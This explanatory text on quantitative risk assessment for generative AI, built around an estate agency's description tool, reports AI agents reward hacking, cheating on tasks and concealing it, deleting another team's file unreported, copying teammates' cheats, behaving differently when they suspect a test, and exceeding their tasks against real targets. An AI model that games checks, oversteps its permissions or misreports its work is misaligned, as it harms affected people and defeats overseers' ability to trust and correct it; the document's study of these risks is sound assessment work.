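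The two cards also score consistency differently. AWS normally averages the agent's results over five runs, whereas a prompt counts towards Nova 2 Lite's robustness score only if the model gets every variation right. A system that succeeds on four of five phrasings of a request would score 80% as an average but zero under the stricter rule. The stricter rule suits the estate agency better, because owners will phrase their requests differently and each of them needs a correct description.

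### From samples to likelihoods

The agency can estimate its own rates by generating a sample of descriptions and checking them. If it checks 3,000 and finds no leaked private details, the true rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily be missing from a sample.

If each description leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n descriptions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

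(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 3,000 clean descriptions, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 20,000 descriptions a year, this allows up to 20 leaks a year, so the team could not rate leaks as "highly unlikely", which on the course text's scale means less than once a decade, or less than 1 in 200,000 descriptions. To support that rating, it would need about 600,000 clean descriptions, or 30 years of the agency's output. A computer could generate them quickly, but a person who spent a minute checking each one would need 10,000 hours.

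Testing the safeguards separately takes fewer samples. In its earlier rating, the agency assumed that 1 in 10,000 raw descriptions contains a leak and that the filter and human reader together let through 1 leak in 40. The team could plant 400 private details in draft descriptions and count how many get through. If 10 do, the estimated miss rate is 2.5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4.2%. With a raw rate of 1 in 10,000, any miss rate below 5% keeps leaks rarer than once a decade, so 400 planted details could replace 600,000 samples.

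This only works if the team knows the raw rate. Suppose its figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from 3 leaks in 30,000 raw descriptions. The upper bound on that rate is about 1 in 3,900. Multiplying it by the 4.2% gives roughly 1 leak in 92,000 descriptions, or one every four to five years, which is "possible" rather than "highly unlikely". The risk level is therefore Low on the best estimates and High on cautious ones, and a manager should see both. The planted details must also resemble real ones, including indirect hints at an illness.

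The calculation rests on some other assumptions:

- **The samples are independent.** If the 3,000 descriptions came from only 30 property records, with 100 versions of each, the team might have learned little more than it would from 30 descriptions. The bound would then be closer to 10%.
- **The checker notices every leak.** A checker who spots only half of them doubles the bound to 0.2%, or 40 leaks a year.
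- **Real use resembles the test.** NIST warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real conditions, especially as outputs are sensitive to the wording of prompts and people use these systems in such varied settings.
- **The model stays the same.** AWS advises customers to consider retesting when it releases a new version, and results for the old version may no longer apply.

Sampling can also help with events that nobody has listed. If reviewers read 3,000 descriptions without a checklist and find nothing that could harm someone, the team can put an upper limit on the combined rate of all the problems the reviewers would recognise, including ones the team never thought of. The reviewers would still miss a slight difference in warmth between districts, because it can't be seen in a single description.

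*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) says that measurement has succeeded in other fields, both alone and alongside qualitative assessment. The combination suits a generative system because sampling can show how often the application reveals someone's illness, but people still have to judge how bad that is for that person.

### Release criteria and how to test them

AWS has teams design a system's architecture to meet its release criteria, so teams must set the criteria before they build the system. Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard similarly requires teams to document performance metrics and "Responsible Release Criteria" for them. NIST recommends minimum thresholds as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment, along with a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns in *Define success criteria* that relying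 on a single metric can create false confidence. The condominium application could score well on avoiding invented features by writing almost nothing, so the team would also need a criterion for completeness.

A threshold needs a test that can show whether the system meets it. Suppose the agency allows no more than 1 invented feature in 300 descriptions and checks 3,000 descriptions. An application exactly at the limit would produce 10 invented features on average. If the team accepted any result up to 10, an application slightly worse than the limit would pass about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, the team can accept no more than 4.

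The agency's application invents a feature in 0.3% of descriptions after safeguards, which is just within the limit, but it would pass this test only about 1 time in 20. An application with a rate of 0.1% would pass about 4 times in 5. The team therefore has to build a system with a rate well below the limit, check many more descriptions, or accept less certainty about what it releases.

### When two criteria conflict

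Meeting one release criterion can make another harder to meet. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* gives privacy and transparency as an example. In its three steps, the team maps which metrics compete, sets a limit for each, and documents the final thresholds and the reasons for them.

In the condominium application, the conflict could arise from a feature that lets buyers click on a claim and see the record it came from. The feature helps buyers decide how far to trust a description, but the same record may mention the last occupant's stroke. A stricter privacy filter hides more of the records, including harmless parts. For the first step, the team might test three settings of the filter, each combined with the human reader. These results are invented:

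| Filter setting | Planted details that get through, out of 400 | Upper bound | Claims a buyer can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | About 13% | 97% |
| Medium | 10 | About 4% | 91% |
| Strict | 2 | About 2% | 74% |

If the team had capped the upper bound on missed details at 5% and required buyers to be able to trace at least 90% of claims, only the medium setting would have met both limits. If the team had raised the traceability requirement to 95%, no setting would have passed, and the team would have had to relax a limit or change the design.

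Changing the design is worth trying first. The application could show buyers only the name and date of the source, such as "lease, March 2024", and let authorised agents open the record. Buyers would know where each claim came from and could ask an agent to confirm it, without seeing the medical note. They could not check the wording themselves, so some of the conflict would remain.

A customer can't always redesign the part that causes the conflict. Nova 2 Lite has an optional mode in which the model reasons longer before it answers. According to AWS, this improves its answers, but the customer can't see the reasoning. A company that needs to audit the reasoning may have to choose between better answers and an explanation of them, or use another model.

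If the team relaxes a limit, AWS's third step becomes important. A record of only the final 90% threshold wouldn't show that the team started at 95% and lowered it after seeing the results. The record should include both figures and explain who gains and who loses from the change. A looser privacy limit would mostly help buyers, who could see more of the evidence, at the expense of past occupants, whose details are in it. The team therefore shouldn't decide by asking only buyers.

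## Risks that an assessment of a single use can miss

An estate agency that has assessed the condominium application knows a good deal about property descriptions but very little about what else the underlying model can do. AWS deliberately wrote the Lens for teams with a specific use case, not for designing general-purpose systems such as foundation models. AWS also leaves out practices it considers immature, so the Lens will tend to lag in areas that change quickly, such as monitoring after release.

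Some serious risks therefore fall outside the agency's assessment. The language model could help a stranger plan an attack with a biological weapon, although nobody at the agency will ask it to. If twenty agencies used the same model, their descriptions could together draw buyers away from one district, even if nobody could see the bias in a single agency's descriptions. And if the agency gave the application tools to edit records and send emails, the application would become an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text. One bad action could then cause trouble in places the assessment didn't cover.

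### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Amazon deals with severe misuse in its Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025), which applies to its most advanced models whatever people build with them. Amazon describes the framework as a complement to its work on eight responsible-AI dimensions. It sets a "critical capability threshold" in each of three domains:

- **Weapons:** The model can guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
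- **Cyberattacks:** The model enables a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation.
- **Automated AI research:** The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of further models that pose severe risks.

In the first two domains, the model must provide "material uplift", which means help beyond what a person could get from a search engine or other public tools.

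Amazon first tests a model's capabilities. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they work, for example whether an attacker can still get dangerous help from the model. Senior leaders review the results before deciding whether to launch it. Amazon commits not to launch a model while its safeguards are inadequate.

Unlike a risk record, a threshold has no entry for likelihood. Amazon treats the capability itself as a hazard and acts on it without estimating how many people want to build a weapon or how many of them would use its model. This is sensible when the harm would be extreme and nobody has a usable estimate of the likelihood, but the result can't then go in a risk matrix beside the agency's ratings.

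The framework's firmest commitments concern public release, which is a weakness. Amazon also evaluates models during training, but a developer could spend months using an unreleased model to automate AI research. Unreleased systems can also harm outsiders. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

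### What Amazon found in Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon staff applied the framework to Nova 2.0 Lite, the language model whose service card reports a 98% rate of safe responses. They found it below all three thresholds (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*).

| Domain | Main tests | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge, and an outside study with nearly 800 participants | Below the threshold overall, but the model improved parts of the planning of radiological attacks |
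| Cyberattacks | Knowledge tests, 40 security challenges, and expert testing in realistic networks | The model solved 10% of the challenges alone and 15% with guidance |
| Automated AI research | Open-ended machine-learning tasks | Sensible plans, but basic mistakes in carrying them out |

Benchmarks alone could mislead, because a model can answer an expert's questions without being able to lead a beginner through months of practical work. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the model scored 29%, while expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. The study with participants is better evidence of whether the model can guide a beginner, because it measured what people could do with the model's help.

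That study, by the firm Nemesys Insights, also found the radiological problem. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Krishna and colleagues don't report the size of the improvement or the size needed to cross the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came. The thresholds are defined in words, so somebody has to judge whether "meaningful" help with planning amounts to reliable help with building and using a weapon.

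The finding that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the threshold for AI research is easier to accept. In one task, the model tried to repair a damaged language model by copying in parts of the wrong size. In another, it had to design and train a small model but overlooked the training. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the finding. But METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, so it checked Amazon's interpretation of the tests more than the tests themselves.

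Nova Act, Amazon's agent for web browsers, runs on a customised version of the same model, and Krishna and colleagues regard the results as indicative for it too. This is plausible for knowledge of weapons, but an employer can't tell from the results whether the agent will submit the wrong benefits application, because none of the thresholds concerns an agent that makes mistakes in following an ordinary instruction or does more than it was told to.

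### Effects that build up across many systems

The bias of the twenty agencies is hard to detect at the scale of a single agency. Detecting a gap as small as the earlier one in the use of "sought-after" requires nearly 10,000 descriptions from each district. An agency that publishes 500 a year in each has only about a 1 in 10 chance of finding it. Twenty such agencies together have enough descriptions, but only someone who can see all of them, such as the model's supplier or a regulator, could run the test.

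EU law partly addresses effects of this size. Besides its general definition of risk, the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, and assess and reduce that risk.

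This definition includes reach, which an assessor can easily miss by rating the harm to one person at a time. It also puts the duty on the developer, who can see effects across many customers better than an estate agency can. But it excludes a lot by requiring a link to high-impact capabilities. If the twenty agencies used a small, cheap model, their combined effect on the district would be the same, yet it wouldn't be a systemic risk under the Act. Even with a larger model, one could argue that slightly cooler adjectives have little to do with its high-impact capabilities. The definition therefore fits the misuse of powerful models better than the gradual buildup of small harms.

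In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed evaluating such systems in three layers. The capability layer covers what a system and its parts can produce, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. For the condominium application, this would mean checking descriptions for invented features, observing whether buyers believe them, and measuring sales across the city. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations covered only the capability layer.

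*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, a 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers, called for measures that reflect real-world performance, refinement of those measures over time, and institutions to support the work. Amazon's study with nearly 800 participants is a large-scale example of evaluation at the human interaction layer. Systemic impact remains harder to evaluate before release because it depends on how many people adopt the system and what else changes at the same time.

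### Tracing a chain of events

Engineers have long analysed accidents that involve several steps. Probabilistic risk assessment, the tradition in which Kaplan and Garrick wrote, became prominent during the Apollo space programme and is common in nuclear power. Analysts identify sequences of events that could lead to a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate the probability of each sequence.

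*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to general-purpose systems. Assessors start from the system's features, including its capabilities, knowledge and available actions, and ask what hazards each could create. They then trace pathways from those hazards to harm in society, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one for each tenfold step. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

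Suppose the estate agency lets the application publish its own descriptions and correct the property records. The checking software blocks about 340 descriptions a year because they mention a feature that isn't in the record. The application could get a blocked description published by deleting the invented balcony, as the agency wants, or by adding a balcony to the record. If it changed the record, a valuer or an insurer might later rely on it, although neither has ever used the application. The agency could estimate the pathway like this, with invented figures:

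| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The software blocks a description | 340 a year |
| The application changes the record instead of the text | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 blocked descriptions |
| Someone relies on the false record before anyone corrects it | Between 1 in 10 and every time |
| Someone relies on a false record because of the application | Between once in about 30 years and 3.4 times a year |

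Each uncertain step covers a tenfold range, so the result covers a hundredfold range. In the course text's matrix, that range runs from "highly unlikely" to "possible", so an event of major severity could be rated Low or High. The pathway is still useful because it shows which steps could be prevented. For example, if the application can read the records but not edit them, the second step can't happen.

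The agency could easily have missed this event in its original assessment. It based its residual rating for invented features on the assumption that the software compares each description with an independent record, but the new tools let the application change the record as well.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why traditional versions of the method fit AI badly. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Unlike grid equipment, a neural network can also get around safeguards and fail in ways that aren't on any diagram.

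Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation uses wide bands to deal with the shortage of data, but it can't include pathways that nobody has thought of. Adding up the listed pathways gives the total risk only if the list is complete. They recommend an ample margin for unknown risks and accept that no current method can guarantee safety. Choosing the margin would itself be a judgement, and for a system with many tools it might matter more than all the calculated figures.

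### Agents that cheat on their tasks

An application that edits the record to satisfy the checking software is "reward hacking". It scores well without doing the job. NIST links the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. If developers design the training tasks carelessly, the model can learn unintended shortcuts that earn the reward.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't predict how often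 an agent would cheat in an average working day. But they show that the choice of model can change the likelihood of cheating by a factor of nearly 80.

Faisal describes a case that is hard to place among AWS's dimensions. An agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

Security doesn't fit well, because AWS's definition concerns theft and adversarial inputs, and the case had no attacker. Safety covers misuse, but nobody misused the agent. Robustness means achieving correct outputs, and the deletion increased the store's free space, which is the obvious measure of success, so an automatic test of free space would pass it. Veracity would cover a false statement that nobody needed the file, but the agent made no statement about it.

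Controllability is the dimension that fits best, because the most direct fix is a permission system that stops the agent from deleting other teams' files. But an assessor who read AWS's definition of controllability would probably ask whether staff can switch the agent off, and might never ask whether it will take a shortcut while everything seems to be going well.

That question matters more when an agent conceals what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. A team that relied on the agent's own account of its work could badly underestimate the likelihood of cheating.

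Gray Swan places cheating under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risk areas, which it separates from general risks such as bias and data protection. That category seems too severe for a deleted file, which AWS's procedure would probably rate as low or moderate severity. The two classifications are compatible if the deletion is the adverse event and the tendency to cheat is the hazard. The same tendency could lead to a much worse event if somebody put the agent in charge of a hospital's records.

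Reports from users also suggest that most events are small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, ranging from overeagerness to destructive actions. An AI model rated 79% of them as negligible or minor, and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. The collection also does not count the tasks that went well, so an assessor can use it for examples and a rough idea of severity, but not to estimate likelihood.

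A rate measured on one agent may not hold for a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had passed, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

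These results undermine the assumption that errors are independent. An agency that measured a 2% cheating rate for one agent and then ran 50 agents with a shared log might expect about one to cheat on a given job. But if one agent's trick appeared in the log, most of the others might copy it. The agency would need to test the agents together, and to remove cheats from the log as well as reject them.

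### Models that suspect a test

Even when a team tests its agents thoroughly, the agents may recognise the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release evaluation in which, in 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. An assessor needs that information to correct the measured likelihood of an adverse event.

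Evidence is mixed on how a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, tests that Fable 5.2 can recognise as tests make it seem much more honest than it is.

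OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its success rate rose substantially when it was told the test's real purpose and fell substantially when it was told a false one. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore fail a test even if it would handle the same task correctly in ordinary work.

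A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation with live internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain its behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

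No standard correction could cover all these cases. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how the system behaves in tests. To learn how it behaves in real use, the agency would have to release it to a few staff, limit what it can change, and inspect the records it edits. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, but this is easier for an organisation with many real transcripts than for a small customer.

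### A longer list or a second assessment

AWS updates its list of dimensions as AI evolves, so it could cover the missing risks by adding dimensions or widening the existing ones. This would work well for cheating. If controllability included whether a system stays within the actions its users have authorised, assessors would have a reason to look for shortcuts. The agency can test for shortcuts in its own application and fix the problem by removing the system's permission to edit records.

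Widening the list works badly for severe misuse. An estate agency can't run a study with 800 participants, and the result would be much the same for every product built on the model. The risk rating would also be useless, because the course text's risk matrix rates an event of extreme severity High even if it is highly unlikely. Every product for which a team recorded a weapons event, including the condominium application, would therefore have at least one High in its summary, and managers would soon learn to ignore that rating.

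Amazon keeps two assessments within one governance programme. The developer tests the model's dangerous capabilities, and each team assesses its own use. The people who know most about each subject therefore assess it, but both assessments can miss some risks. None of Amazon's three thresholds covers cheating on ordinary tasks, and both assessments may miss the combined bias of twenty agencies. A customer could also misread Amazon's conclusion that Nova 2.0 Lite is "safe for public release", which concerns the framework's severe risks, not the accuracy of a service charge.

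It is probably better to keep severe misuse in a separate assessment, widen controllability to cover agents that overstep, and have a supplier or regulator with data from many customers assess accumulated effects. A written record would need to link the assessments. The agency could record which version of the model it uses, which of the developer's results it relies on, and which tools it has added. If it later let the application edit property records, its staff could see which earlier results no longer applied.
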